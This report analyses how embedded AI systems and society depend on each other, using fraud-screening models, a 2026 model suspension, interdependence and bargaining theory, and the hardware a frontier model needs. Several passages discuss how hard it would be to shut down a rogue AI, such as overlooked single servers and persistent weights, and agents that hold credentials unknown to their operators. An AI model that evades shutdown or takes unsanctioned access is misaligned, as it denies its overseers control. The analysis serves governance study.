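# Embedded AI and the infrastructure it runs on: who depends more on whom

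## What does an embedded AI depend on, and who depends on it?

Embedded AI is an AI system that an organisation has built into its routine work, so that the work stops or gets worse without it. People depend on the system for tasks such as approving payments, writing code or routing parcels. The system also depends on people, who own and look after all the chips, electricity, buildings and network connections it runs on. In this report, "reverse dependence" means the system's dependence on people.

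People can switch off an embedded AI because it depends on them (reverse dependence), but doing so is disruptive because they also depend on it. The disruption is likely to be greatest at a chokepoint, a point in a network that much of the traffic must pass through and that is hard to go around. A party at a chokepoint has positional leverage, meaning influence that comes from its place in the network rather than from what it owns. Card payments have chokepoints, and AI already works at some of them.

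### A model that screens card payments

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud-screening model at Ant International, a payments company that serves merchants in Asia and elsewhere. Each card payment triggers one request for a risk score. Software first gathers the details of the payment and the past behaviour of the user, the card and the device, which the model uses to produce a score. A separate program, the strategy platform, combines the score with the company's rules and decides what happens to the payment. The whole process has to finish within 250 milliseconds. The model takes only 47 milliseconds of that on average, and about 80 or less for 99% of requests.

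In a trial from June 8 to October 14, 2026, Ant split 30% of its platform's transactions at random, in roughly equal parts, among the new model and two older systems. One older system was a set of decision trees that Ant refits from time to time, and the other was an earlier neural network. For the first eight weeks, the systems only scored payments. From August 3, the scores drove real decisions, and each system could trigger an intervention on at most 0.5% of payments. In that second stage, chargebacks (payments that the cardholder disputes and the bank reverses), measured as a share of payment value, were 28% lower under the new model than under the trees, and about 13% lower under the older neural network than under the trees.

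Ant's own figures suggest that if it switched the new model off and sent that traffic back to the older neural network, chargebacks on the traffic would rise by roughly a fifth. The loss would be significant, but payments would continue.

### Downstream: who needs the answer

Ant needs the score to make its decision, and merchants need that decision before they ship anything. These merchants include a global online marketplace, travel companies and sellers of digital entertainment. The cardholder wants the purchase to go through, and the bank that issued the card has to handle the dispute if the purchase turns out to be fraudulent. Most of these people have no contact with the model and no reason to know it exists.

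Other payment companies work on a larger scale. Mastercard reported in 2024 that its scoring system helped banks assess 143 billion transactions a year, and that a newer version would add its contribution in under 50 milliseconds. Visa sells card-issuing banks a similar score, which draws on up to 400 attributes of a payment and reaches the bank at the moment of authorization. The bank still decides whether to approve the payment. The shopper therefore relies on the merchant, the merchant on the bank's approval, and the bank, to some degree, on the card network's score.

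Depending on a function is different from depending on the model that performs it. Ant's platform depends heavily on having some fraud check. If no score arrived, the company would have to choose within a quarter of a second between letting payments through unscreened and refusing them, and either choice would cost it money almost immediately. The platform depends much less on this particular model, because two others can do the same job somewhat worse. People who say society "depends on AI" usually don't specify which kind of dependence they mean.

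The gap between them can close, though. Ant has also trained the model to choose the channel for each payment, and Han and colleagues report a payment success rate 2.16% better than that of the company's previous routing model. A single request can now serve both purposes. Each job Ant adds to the model is another that would go wrong at the same time if the model disappeared. The older systems also become worse substitutes if nobody keeps them up to date.

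### Upstream: what the model needs in order to answer

The model consists of its weights, a file of numbers set during training. Ant's model has about 6.9 billion of them. At two bytes per number, a common format, the file would take up about 14 gigabytes and fit on a memory stick. The file does nothing until a computer loads the weights into memory and runs a payment's details through them to produce a score. Engineers call this step inference. Each running copy of the model is an instance, and one file can supply any number of instances.

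Inference consists of an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, and an accelerator is a chip built for that kind of work. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Ant's model service uses an Nvidia A10, which is far from the most powerful GPU on the market. The chip sits in a server, in a data center that supplies electricity and removes heat, and a network connects the server to the payment platform. If the company rents the machine, it also needs a cloud account, which the provider can suspend. Accelerators wear out, so the service also depends on Nvidia and the factories that make its chips for replacements. Loss of power stops a server at once unless batteries or generators take over, while a halt in chip supplies might go unnoticed for a long time.

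A utility can cut off a data center's electricity, but many data centers disconnecting suddenly can also harm the utility. *The grid's new threat*, in Business Report, relays a Wall Street Journal story about the risk to the power grid when dozens of very large data centers disconnect at the same time.

Ant's model also depends on Ant's data. It scores a payment by comparing it with histories that Ant has collected and with a map of links between users that Ant computes in advance. A thief who stole the weights and bought an A10 could run the model but would have neither the histories nor the map.

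A company's own choices partly determine how much of this chain it controls. *SR-Fraud* (2026) compares two ways of using a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to screen for fraud. In the first, the payment company sends each case to a commercial model over the internet and pays by the amount of text processed. It needs no GPU, but it relies on the developer to keep offering the model at a tolerable price. In the second, the company runs a smaller model of 9 billion weights on one GPU of its own, at $34 a day. After extra training, the small model detected fraud about as well as the commercial setup. However, its knowledge is stored in its weights, so the company has to retrain and reinstall it to keep up with new kinds of fraud. A company that chooses the second option depends on its own engineers and hardware instead of an AI developer.

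The fraud models are tiny compared with a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, which needs far more hardware for each instance. But running a frontier model takes much less computing power than training it. A system could therefore run in many more places than could have trained it, and those places are smaller and harder to spot, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study by political scientists of whether US authorities could stop an AI by cutting its electricity.

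### Why a stopped model still exists

Switching off a server ends the instances running on it, and anything in their working memory is lost unless someone has saved it. The weights stay on disk wherever anyone has copied them, and a new instance that loads the same file will behave as the old one did. Disconnection, meaning any act that separates an AI system from its users or from the hardware, power or network it needs, is therefore reversible by default, whereas destroying a model would mean deleting every copy of its weights.

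In June 2026, the American AI developer Anthropic disabled two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a step it could reverse without retraining them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on June 12 to end all access to the models by foreign nationals, including its own employees. It concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The government later lifted the restrictions, and the Russian site The Geek reports in *Claude Fable 5 возвращается* that access to Fable 5 was to start returning on July 1.

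This has two limits. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anybody may download and run, cannot stop the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, states that such models "cannot be recalled once released". In the other direction, a stored model becomes outdated. Fraudsters keep changing their methods, as Han and colleagues point out, so a fraud-detection model restored after two years on a disk would be intact but possibly not much use.

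### The parties, and whose leverage it is

Five parties appear in both cases, and much loose talk about "AI power" comes from running them together.

| Party | What it does | Fraud screening at Ant | The June 2026 suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Produces the output | The fraud model and the software around it | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Developer | Trains the model and holds the weights | Ant International | Anthropic |
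| Operator | Runs the data center or cloud that serves the model | Ant, or a cloud company if Ant rents its GPUs | Anthropic, with any cloud company that hosts its models |
| Customer | Relies on the output | Merchants, banks, cardholders | Subscribers and firms that had built on the models |
| State | Makes law and can give orders to the others | Regulators wherever Ant does business | The US government |

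In June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners away from its best AI models, and Anthropic complied. *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), on the Estonian site am.ee, describes the effects on customers: open Fable 5 sessions ended in an error, requests from other companies' software stopped working, and new sessions moved to the customer's default model or to an older one, Opus 4.8. A British minister responded by talking about technological sovereignty. The government and Anthropic negotiated over the two models. The Geek, citing Politico, reports that the government relented after Anthropic promised to detect risks better and to work with it on new releases.

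Payments follow the same pattern. Stripe, a payments company, advertises that it processed $1.9 trillion in payments in 2025 and that any given charge has a 92% likelihood of coming from a card it has seen before. That puts Stripe in a strong position to spot fraud, and it would keep that position if it replaced its fraud model, because the new model would have the same card data. Ant's trial comes close to demonstrating that such models are replaceable. The company randomly assigned live payments to one of three models, and the platform went on working. Ant also fixed the share of payments on which any model could trigger an intervention. The model ranks payments by risk, and it cannot withhold the ranking until somebody meets a demand.

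For most purposes today, "the AI has leverage" is shorthand for "the firm that runs the AI has leverage", and it does little harm. It starts to mislead when the firm can no longer replace the model because the older systems and the people who understood them are gone. The firm still formally holds the position that gives it leverage, but it has to accept whatever the model does there. The shorthand also misleads when the AI system can act for itself. Colgan and colleagues say that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision) have already acquired and used credentials and accounts unknown to their operators. Unlike a fraud model that only returns a number, an agent with its own access to other organisations' systems can affect them to some extent without going through the firm.

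### Two claims to test

Some argue that people have the last word over AI because they control the machines it runs on. Others argue that a system built into enough services cannot in practice be shut down, whoever controls the machines. Both claims are common and sound plausible.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call switching off a model a practical and effective safeguard in many settings, provided that the model runs on known infrastructure. They also argue that an organisation with the technical ability to stop a system can face "strong practical pressures to keep it running". The organisation can keep its legal authority and physical access but have no workable alternative to the system.

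Each claim must be more precise before anyone can test it. The first refers to a plug, but there is no single plug to pull. Axios, in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), points out that companies can turn off individual servers but that the strongest systems run across many. Colgan and colleagues examine each party that would have to act (the developer, cloud provider, data center operator, network carriers and electricity utility) and find a way for each step to fail. They also conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and legally cut the power. So the first claim has to specify who controls which connection, and whether that party can and will cut it in time.

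In the second claim, "cannot" mostly means "would not, given the consequences", and the consequences depend on what alternatives remain. The June suspension is a weak test of the claim, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and a substitute from the same company was available. Ant's fraud model is a somewhat better test, and there the claim looks false for now, since unplugging the model would raise chargebacks on the affected payments by only about a fifth. The claim would look more plausible if Ant shut down the two older systems and came to rely on the same model to route payments.

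## When does being the less dependent side give power?

Both claims assume that when two parties need each other, the one that could manage better alone can get its way. Scholars call a relationship asymmetric interdependence when a break would hurt both sides but hurt one more. They developed the idea for trading countries and for small groups of people, and they also studied cases in which the less dependent side still lost.

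### Dependence is what a break would cost

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that what a country gains from trade is also what it would lose if the trade stopped. A government can interrupt its own country's trade, so it can threaten its trading partners with that loss. The threat is stronger against partners that gain more. Trade can therefore make two countries richer and still give one power over the other.

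Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, applied the same reasoning to all kinds of relations. He defined dependence as the opportunity cost of breaking a relation, meaning what a party would lose by switching to its next best alternative. Someone with only one drugstore within fifty miles depends on it, while someone with ten within walking distance doesn't depend on any one of them. Strictly speaking, a party said to have "no alternative" has only alternatives that require more than it is willing or able to give up. The party must also want what the relation provides, so Baldwin doubts that cornering the market in brussels sprouts would give anyone much power over others.

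Baldwin also insists on specifying who depends on whom, and for what. The United States might depend on Saudi Arabia for oil, but it did not depend on Saudi Arabia in arms talks. He doubts that anyone can add such dependencies up into a net figure, because politics has no equivalent of money in which to express all the costs. Comparing how much society and AI depend on each other therefore makes sense for a particular service and a particular kind of break, but probably not in general.

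### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, put the link between dependence and power into an equation. Emerson, a sociologist, objected to calling a person or group "powerful" without adding over whom. In his theory, B's dependence on A rises with B's stake in goals that A can help or hinder, and it falls as B finds it easier to reach those goals elsewhere. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. The central claim is that the two are equal:

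power of A over B = dependence of B on A

The same equation with the letters swapped gives B's power over A. If both sides depend on each other heavily and equally, neither dominates, but each can still influence the other a great deal. Emerson claimed only the direction in which stake and alternatives each affect dependence, and left it to experiment to find how they combine into a number. Two experiments he mentions fit those directions. People conformed more to a group when they had a greater stake in it, and less when other groups accepted them.

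One of his examples is a pair of children who have only each other to play with. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them, who now has an alternative and slowly comes to dominate the other. Emerson expected lopsided relations like this to be unstable, because the stronger side uses its power and so gives the weaker side a reason to change something. He found four changes that restore the balance:

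- The weaker side comes to want less of what the stronger side offers. The dominated child loses some interest in playing.
- The weaker side finds another source, such as a new friend. Ant had an alternative of this kind in its two older fraud models.
- The weaker side gives the stronger one a greater stake in the relation. Groups do this by granting status to their most valued members, who could most easily leave.
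- The weaker parties join together, so that the stronger one can no longer turn from one to another. Emerson's example is organised labour.

He distinguished these from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker side changes its values until obeying no longer hurts. The relation then feels better but stays just as unequal, as when a firm no longer minds meeting its supplier's demands.

### Losing at once and losing for good

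Emerson's equation leaves out time. A break in the relationship may do great harm on the first day and very little a year later, and the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye built their theory around that difference. *Interdependence in World Politics*, the opening chapter of their book *Power and Interdependence* (1977), defines sensitivity as the harm an outside change does before the affected side has altered its policies, and vulnerability as the harm it still does afterwards.

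If two countries each import 35% of their oil but only one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost, the other is far more vulnerable to a price rise. Keohane and Nye also graph three imaginary countries hit by the same shock. Country A suffers the most at first, but it changes policy and its costs fall almost to nothing, while the costs of the other two stay high. A count of current imports would have ranked A as the most dependent. For the same reason, they point out, knowing that the United States imported about 85% of its bauxite revealed little about its vulnerability without an estimate of the time and money needed to obtain a substitute.

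Keohane and Nye's main case is the grain trade between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1972 to 1975. Soviet purchases drove up American grain prices sharply, so the United States was highly sensitive to the trade. But if the trade had stopped, the American government could have stored grain, let prices fall or sent more food aid abroad, while the Soviet Union would have had to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. Keohane and Nye conclude that the United States could use the trade as a bargaining tool, as long as its government controlled the policy rather than the interest groups that profited from the trade.

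They expect an advantage in sensitivity alone to last only while the rules stay fixed. For example, an oil company's contract may let it set output and prices, so the host government's revenue depends on the company's decisions. But the company loses its advantage once the government finds that it can change the contract on its own and bear the consequences.

Baldwin accepts that the two concepts differ but disputes the name "sensitivity interdependence". Buyers who switch easily between foreign and domestic goods respond strongly to small price changes, but they would lose little if the foreign goods disappeared. Buyers can therefore be highly sensitive without being very dependent in the ordinary sense. Similarly, an AI outage that disrupts a firm for an afternoon is poor evidence of what the firm would lose over a year without the system.

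### What each side gets in a bargain

None of this yields a figure for how much the less dependent side can obtain. The mathematician John Nash provided one in 1950. Suppose A and B can earn S together if they agree. If they fail to agree, A gets a and B gets b, their disagreement payoffs. Under Nash's solution, A receives the amount x that makes the product (x − a) × (S − x − b) as large as possible. The two brackets are the gains that A and B make by agreeing, and they always add up to S − a − b, the surplus. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal, so each side takes half the surplus:

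x = a + (S − a − b) / 2

This version assumes that both sides value each extra dollar equally. Nash showed that no other rule meets a short list of conditions, such as wasting nothing and giving equal shares to parties in identical positions. A party gains 50 cents in the bargain for every dollar by which it raises its own disagreement payoff or lowers the other side's.

Suppose a mine and a neighbouring smelter earn $100,000 a week together. During a stoppage, the mine could earn $10,000 a week by hiring out its machines, and the smelter could earn $30,000 by melting scrap. The surplus from working together is therefore $60,000, and splitting it equally gives the mine $40,000 and the smelter $60,000. The mine could also leave for good and earn $35,000 a week under a contract with a distant smelter, which economists call its outside option. The formula uses only one disagreement payoff for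 the mine, and both $10,000 and $35,000 are candidates.

Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky settled the matter in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986) by modelling the haggling itself. The parties take turns to make offers, say one a week, and each would rather have money now than later. Let r, slightly below 1, be the value today of a dollar next week. Call the surplus s, and let p be the part of it that the party making an offer can keep. The other party can accept s − p now. Or it can refuse, live on its stoppage income for a week and then make its own offer and keep p. Waiting makes that worth only r × p, so it accepts anything at least as good. The first party offers exactly that much:

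s − p = r × p, and therefore p = s / (1 + r)

When offers follow each other quickly, r is close to 1 and p is close to half of s. This is Nash's formula, with the stoppage incomes as a and b.

In this model, by contrast, an outside option matters only if it is worth more than the mine already expects to get. The mine expects $40,000, so the smelter can ignore a threat to leave for $35,000. If a new railway raised the distant offer to $50,000, the smelter would have to match it, but the mine would not also get half of any surplus.

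Binmore and his co-authors also studied a version in which neither side loses anything by waiting, but each refused offer carries a risk that the relation ends for good against the wishes of both. A bank might withdraw its loan from the project. In this version, the formula uses what each side would earn after a final break. If the mine could earn $35,000 a week, and the smelter only $20,000 in the long run because the scrap would run out, the surplus is $45,000 and the mine gets the larger share.

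| Situation (thousands of dollars a week) | Mine's fallback | Smelter's fallback | Mine gets | Smelter gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoppage; mine could leave for 35 | 10 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| Stoppage; mine could leave for 50 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Risk of a final break that neither side controls | 35 | 20 | 57.5 | 42.5 |

Neither side's resources change between the first row and the last. The smelter is stronger if both fear a long stoppage, but the mine is stronger if both fear the end of the relationship. So there may be no single answer to which side is less dependent, even if every number is known.

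The model also conflicts with Emerson's theory, in which any alternative makes a party less dependent and so weakens the other side's power. In the first row, the mine's alternative does not help it. Even a decent fallback, if worse than the current deal, may give a party no advantage in a negotiation over delay.

A party that has already bargained for the best terms it can get has no leverage left for political demands. At $40,000 and $60,000, a stoppage would cost the mine and the smelter $30,000 a week each. The smelter already gets its advantage through the price it pays for ore. If it now demanded that the mine dismiss its director, a stoppage would cost it as much as it cost the mine, so it would probably have to offer something in return. When one side would clearly lose more than the other, the likely reason is that the terms are out of date or that somebody could not or did not bargain.

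### Why the stronger side sometimes loses

Keohane and Nye call asymmetric interdependence a first approximation and give several reasons why it fails to predict outcomes. One is that the weaker side may care more. The United States had far greater resources than North Vietnam but could not coerce it. Their explanation is that the more dependent side can be more willing to suffer. According to Baldwin, Hirschman similarly argued in *Beyond asymmetry*, a critique of his own earlier work, that stronger motivation may help dependent countries make up for their disadvantage.

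Counting motivation as part of dependence could repair the theory, but only if there is some way to measure how much a party needs something besides watching whether it gives in. Otherwise, "the less dependent side wins" is true by definition and predicts nothing. Baldwin warns against such circular claims. He finds the theory more useful when it links two separate matters, such as Japan's need for Saudi oil and Japan's position on the Arab-Israeli dispute. A claim about such a link could turn out to be false.

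A threat from the stronger side isn't necessarily believable. Baldwin retells a story by the British writer Norman Angell about two men in a leaking boat, one rowing and the other bailing. The rower, who may well be the stronger man, threatens to throw the bailer overboard unless he works harder, and the bailer points out that the rower would then drown too. But a country can be influenced without anyone threatening it. If Japan depends on Saudi oil, its government may adjust its policy to what it thinks the Saudis want, and the Saudis may not know. An observer who looks only for explicit demands would miss this influence.

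States and societies are also made up of groups that can disagree. In the grain case, the American advantage would have vanished if groups with a stake in the trade had taken over the policy. After 1973, disagreement at home slowed American efforts to form a new energy policy, although the country had more options than Japan. Keohane and Nye note that a smaller state may be more united than a larger one and negotiate better as a result. A society is even less united than a government, so when somebody claims that society could do without a certain AI system, it is fair to ask who would lose out and whether they could block the decision.

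The side under pressure can also respond with a different kind of power. When the United States exploited Japan's vulnerability to an economic embargo in 1940–41, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and the Philippines. Keohane and Nye rank military force above economic vulnerability, and vulnerability above sensitivity, but using a stronger kind of power also requires greater sacrifices. They add that a side is most likely to escalate when it is weak in one kind of power and stronger in the next one up.

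Three decades later, in *The old IPE and the new*, a look back at the study of international political economy, Keohane (2009) admitted that the theories he, Nye and others had developed took for granted a hierarchy of rich over poor countries. He expected this bias to keep hampering the field until more scholars from countries such as Brazil, India and China became prominent in it. His warning seems relevant wherever the parties' positions are changing quickly, since a theorist can easily mistake the present ranking for a permanent one.

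### What the theory requires of an AI system

Baldwin distinguishes two old meanings of "depend". In the first, a thing's state varies with something else, as a lamp's brightness depends on the current. In the second, a party needs something and would be worse off without it. Only the second meaning is connected with power in Emerson's sense, because that power consists in overcoming another party's resistance, and the first kind of dependence need not involve any resistance.

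Ant's fraud model needs a GPU and electricity, but no one has shown that it needs them in any sense that a lamp doesn't. Its engineers have complete control over it and can switch it off without threatening it or offering it anything, so it makes no sense to speak of a bargain between them and the model. In such a case, reverse dependence gives people control but leaves the formula nothing to divide. The parties with something to lose are Ant, its merchants and its suppliers.

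For the theory to apply to the AI system itself, the system must lose something by its own standards when it is stopped. It need not be conscious, because Emerson's "goals" include rewards that an actor obtains without consciously seeking them, and the theorists apply the same ideas to companies and states. A system would arguably qualify if it reliably acted to bring about some result and would fail to do so if people disconnected it. How much it lost would depend on its goal and on whether the stop was temporary or permanent. A system with a deadline might lose everything in a week's pause, while one without a deadline might lose almost nothing as long as somebody kept its weights.

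The system must also be able to act on what it stands to lose, by withholding or changing its work or by moving elsewhere, in a way that changes what the other side gets. Ant's model cannot do this because it only returns a score. The system must act as one party, too. Emerson counts a group as an actor only if its members act as a unit towards others, so thousands of instances of the same model would not qualify just by behaving alike.

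In the June 2026 suspension, only Anthropic and the US government met these conditions. The two bargained over Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AI agents that hold their own credentials come closer to meeting the conditions than those models did, because they can act independently, but it is much harder to establish whether they have anything to lose.

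## What does it take to keep a frontier model running?

An AI system stops when its hardware stops, whether or not it has anything of its own to lose. How much hardware it needs depends on whether the aim is to run one copy or to serve everyone who relies on it. The companies behind the leading closed models publish too little for outsiders to calculate either amount exactly, but anyone can download an open-weight model and measure how much hardware it needs.

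Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a good example because it is very large and close to the frontier. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI concedes that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol overall but reports that K3 did better than the other models it tested.

### The memory that one copy needs

K3 has about 2.78 trillion weights and stores most of them in four bits, or half a byte, each. If all of them were stored that way, they would take up 1.39 terabytes (TB). The actual file is 1.56 TB, about 110 times the size of Ant's fraud model, because small groups of weights share an extra scaling number and some parts of the model use 16 bits per weight.

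Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning most of its weights sit in separate blocks called experts. Each token passes through only 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, so about 103 billion weights, under 4% of the total, act on it. The rest still have to stay in the accelerators' memory because the next token may need different experts.

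Fetching experts from a disk as they are needed would be far too slow. At four bits each, 103 billion weights come to about 52 GB per token, which a disk that delivers 10 GB a second would take about five seconds to supply. AMD's MI355X accelerator can read its own memory at up to 8 TB a second, so eight of them could in theory read the same weights in under a thousandth of a second.

AMD (2026) worked out how K3 fits on a server with eight MI355X accelerators. The software cuts each expert into eight slices and puts one slice on each accelerator. An even split of the file would put 195 GB on each, but the real figure is 205 GB because every accelerator needs its own copy of some parts. Chip makers usually count memory in gibibytes (GiB), which are about 7% larger than gigabytes, and 205 GB is 191 GiB. A single conversation of a million tokens, the longest K3 accepts, adds about 14 GiB of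 working memory:

191.0 + 14.4 = 205.4 GiB, out of 288 GiB on each accelerator

The remaining 83 GiB has to hold everything AMD left out of the estimate, such as the space that accelerators use to exchange results. When AMD tested the set-up, it limited the text to about 16,000 tokens and gave the model 1,319 school mathematics questions to check that it worked properly. AMD makes no claims about speed, so the test doesn't show how many people the server could handle. Each accelerator holds a slice of every expert, so the whole instance stops if one accelerator fails.

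### Machines that are too small

The A10 that Ant uses for fraud screening has 24 GB of memory, enough for less than 2% of K3. Nvidia's H100, a far more powerful chip that became the standard for AI work after 2022, is also too small in the usual group of eight. The cloud company Hyperstack gives the arithmetic in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026):

| Accelerators | Memory on each (GiB) | Weights on each, if split evenly (GiB) | Does K3 fit? |
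|---|---|---|---|
| 8 AMD MI355X | 288 | 182 | Yes |
| 8 Nvidia H100 | 79 | 182 | No |
| 16 Nvidia H100 | 79 | 91 | No |
| 32 Nvidia H100 | 79 | 45 | Yes |

An operator needs 32 H100s to run K3, and can't use 20 or 24, because the number of slices the model is split into must divide evenly into two of its internal dimensions, 96 and 7,168. The largest number that divides both is 32, and it is the only one that leaves enough memory on H100s. Hyperstack ran K3 on four servers of eight H100s each for $64 an hour, a rate for spare capacity that the provider can take back. Each server first had to download the whole model file, which took about 32 minutes. The model was ready to answer 11 minutes after the software started.

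In theory, an operator who accepts slow output could manage with much less. A user of Moonshot AI's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, suggested keeping the experts in ordinary server memory and reading them at about 300 GB a second. The user expected three to six tokens a second from second-hand parts costing under $10,000 but had not built the machine. Others replied that it would be much slower and more expensive. The estimate also assumes half as many active weights as AMD counts, and with AMD's count the ceiling is roughly six tokens a second, for one user at a time. Smaller models need far less than even this setup, so they could run on much more scattered hardware.

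### From one copy to a fleet

*Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind the model-serving program vLLM, reports 118 tokens a second for one user on 16 of Nvidia's recent GB300 accelerators. The speed rose to 370 with a small helper model that guesses several tokens ahead for K3 to check. Another user of Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page ran K3 on 16 older H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, and got only 16.8 tokens a second for one request. With 54 requests at once, the total reached about 147 tokens a second and was still rising.

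Suppose a service built from such H200 machines receives 10 million requests a day, and each needs a 512-token answer, the length used in the test. The service has to produce about 59,000 tokens a second. At 147 tokens a second per instance, it needs about 400 instances, or roughly 6,500 accelerators. Better software and newer chips would reduce that number, perhaps by a lot. But the calculation assumes that requests arrive evenly around the clock, and a real service needs extra machines for its busiest hours.

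Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* puts OpenAI's 2025 fleet at 1.9 gigawatts, with the computing power of 1.7 million H100s, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100. At that rate, the imaginary service would draw about 7 megawatts (MW). A single copy of K3 on 32 H100s would draw about 36 kilowatts, as much as 28 average American homes.

Real services are much larger than the imaginary one. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training and the rest to serve around a billion users, or one H100's worth of computing for every 1,200 users. Google's models handle over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. That is about 20,000 times as many as the imaginary service handles, though it probably includes text the models read, which takes less computing per token than text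 they write.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee, has enough power for about 946 MW of computing hardware, which would run some 26,000 copies of K3 on H100s. In November 2026 Epoch AI ranked it second to New Carlisle, a site that Amazon and Anthropic use, at about 1,037 MW. For comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The data center figures are capacities, so the sites may use less, and Epoch AI expects about one in five of its estimates to be wrong by a factor of more than 1.4.

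Storing a model therefore takes only a disk, and one copy can run on one large server. But an AI gains leverage by answering everyone who relies on it quickly enough. Ant's platform needs a fraud score within 250 milliseconds, while the H200 machines took between 370 and 540 milliseconds just to begin answering a short request. A single copy of K3 could run for years in a rented rack and still be of no use to a payment network.

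The same model can be hard to eliminate, because a single server running it is easy to overlook, and still depend on giant data centers to run the whole fleet. Cutting off the fleet would remove most of the model's leverage even if a few copies kept running.

Serving K3 from a single server is also inefficient. Moonshot AI recommends linking 64 or more accelerators with fast connections. The cloud company DigitalOcean, which uses eight-accelerator servers, notes that each can handle relatively few users at once. Besides owning more machines, large operators therefore have a cost advantage over anyone who runs only a copy or two.

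### Breakdowns, cooling and staff

Large clusters break down often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a cluster of 3,000 GPUs whose average time between failures was 56.6 hours at its best, or about one failure per 170,000 GPU-hours. If GPUs fail independently and at the same rate elsewhere, a server with eight GPUs would fail once every 2.4 years, while a fleet of 100,000 would have a failure every 1.7 hours.

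That rate is probably optimistic. When Meta trained OPT-175B, an earlier language model, on 992 A100 GPUs, it had to restart the job more than 105 times, or about once every 14 hours. At the same rate per GPU, an eight-GPU server would need a restart about every 72 days. Newer chips aren't necessarily more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* notes that the H100 goes less than a third as long between memory errors as the older A100. Studies of disks and ordinary memory, reviewed in *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026), found that parts fail substantially more often in use than their makers' specifications suggest.

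Breakdowns matter less when a fleet of GPUs serves users than when it trains a model. During training, thousands of GPUs work on one calculation, and one fault can halt them all. Instances that serve users run separately, so if a fault takes one out, the others can take over its requests. The service can therefore be much more reliable than any single instance, even though something in a large fleet is nearly always broken. Operators build in similar protection elsewhere. Alibaba, for example, connects each server to two network switches so that one can fail without cutting the server off.

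The protection requires spare machines. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) tracked GPU errors for two and a half years on Delta, a supercomputer with Nvidia A40, A100 and H100 GPUs. The weakest part was a small control processor on the GPU, and errors often spread from the hardware to users' jobs. The paper also simulated larger systems and estimated that operators would need 5–20% more capacity than the work itself required to absorb GPU failures. For the hypothetical service with 6,500 accelerators, that would mean roughly 325 to 1,300 spares.

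Almost all the electricity that goes into a server comes out as heat, which the building has to remove. Epoch AI's power estimates for sites cover only the computing hardware, so it multiplies them by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others to include cooling and other overheads. The cooling equipment is so large that Epoch AI can sometimes infer a site's computing power from satellite images of the equipment. When the cooling fails, operators have to shut servers down quickly to protect them, even if the power is still on.

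Restarting a job is often automatic, but replacing a failed board or repairing a leaking pipe generally takes a person in the building. Software needs maintenance too. When DigitalOcean first ran Moonshot's tests on its K3 service, 30 failed, 26 of them because of one missing feature. The user with 16 H200s had to abandon one serving program because it filled the accelerators' memory. Engineers had to diagnose both problems, neither of which came from the weights.

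### Replacing worn-out and outdated chips

Accelerators can go out of date before they wear out. K3's four-bit format runs directly on Nvidia's newest chips. The H100 and H200 can still run the model, but they have to convert the weights during each calculation, which slows them down. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, and the newer B300 brought in most of it, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An operator that wants to stay competitive on cost has to replace working chips as well as broken ones.

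Only a few companies can supply the replacements. Nvidia and AMD design their accelerators but rely on TSMC in Taiwan to make the advanced chips inside them. TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted beside the processor, comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Each copy of K3 occupies at least 1.56 TB of this memory but uses only a small part of it for each token, which illustrates why the memory is a bottleneck.

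Google's own chips, called TPUs, are an alternative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Broadcom, which helps Google make them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments. TPUs reduce dependence on Nvidia, but they still depend on the rest of the supply chain, including TSMC and high-bandwidth memory. China has been building its own supply chain. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a Huawei site using the company's own Ascend chips has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

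Memory, including ordinary server memory, was in short supply in 2026, partly because makers were giving priority to AI customers. The Hugging Face user who hoped to run K3 cheaply estimated that 1.5 TB of second-hand memory would cost $4,080 to $6,000. One person replied that the same amount of a newer type would cost about $50,000, and another quoted second-hand prices that would come to over $20,000. These prices come from an online argument, but they suggest that even the cheaper way of running a frontier model was expensive by then.

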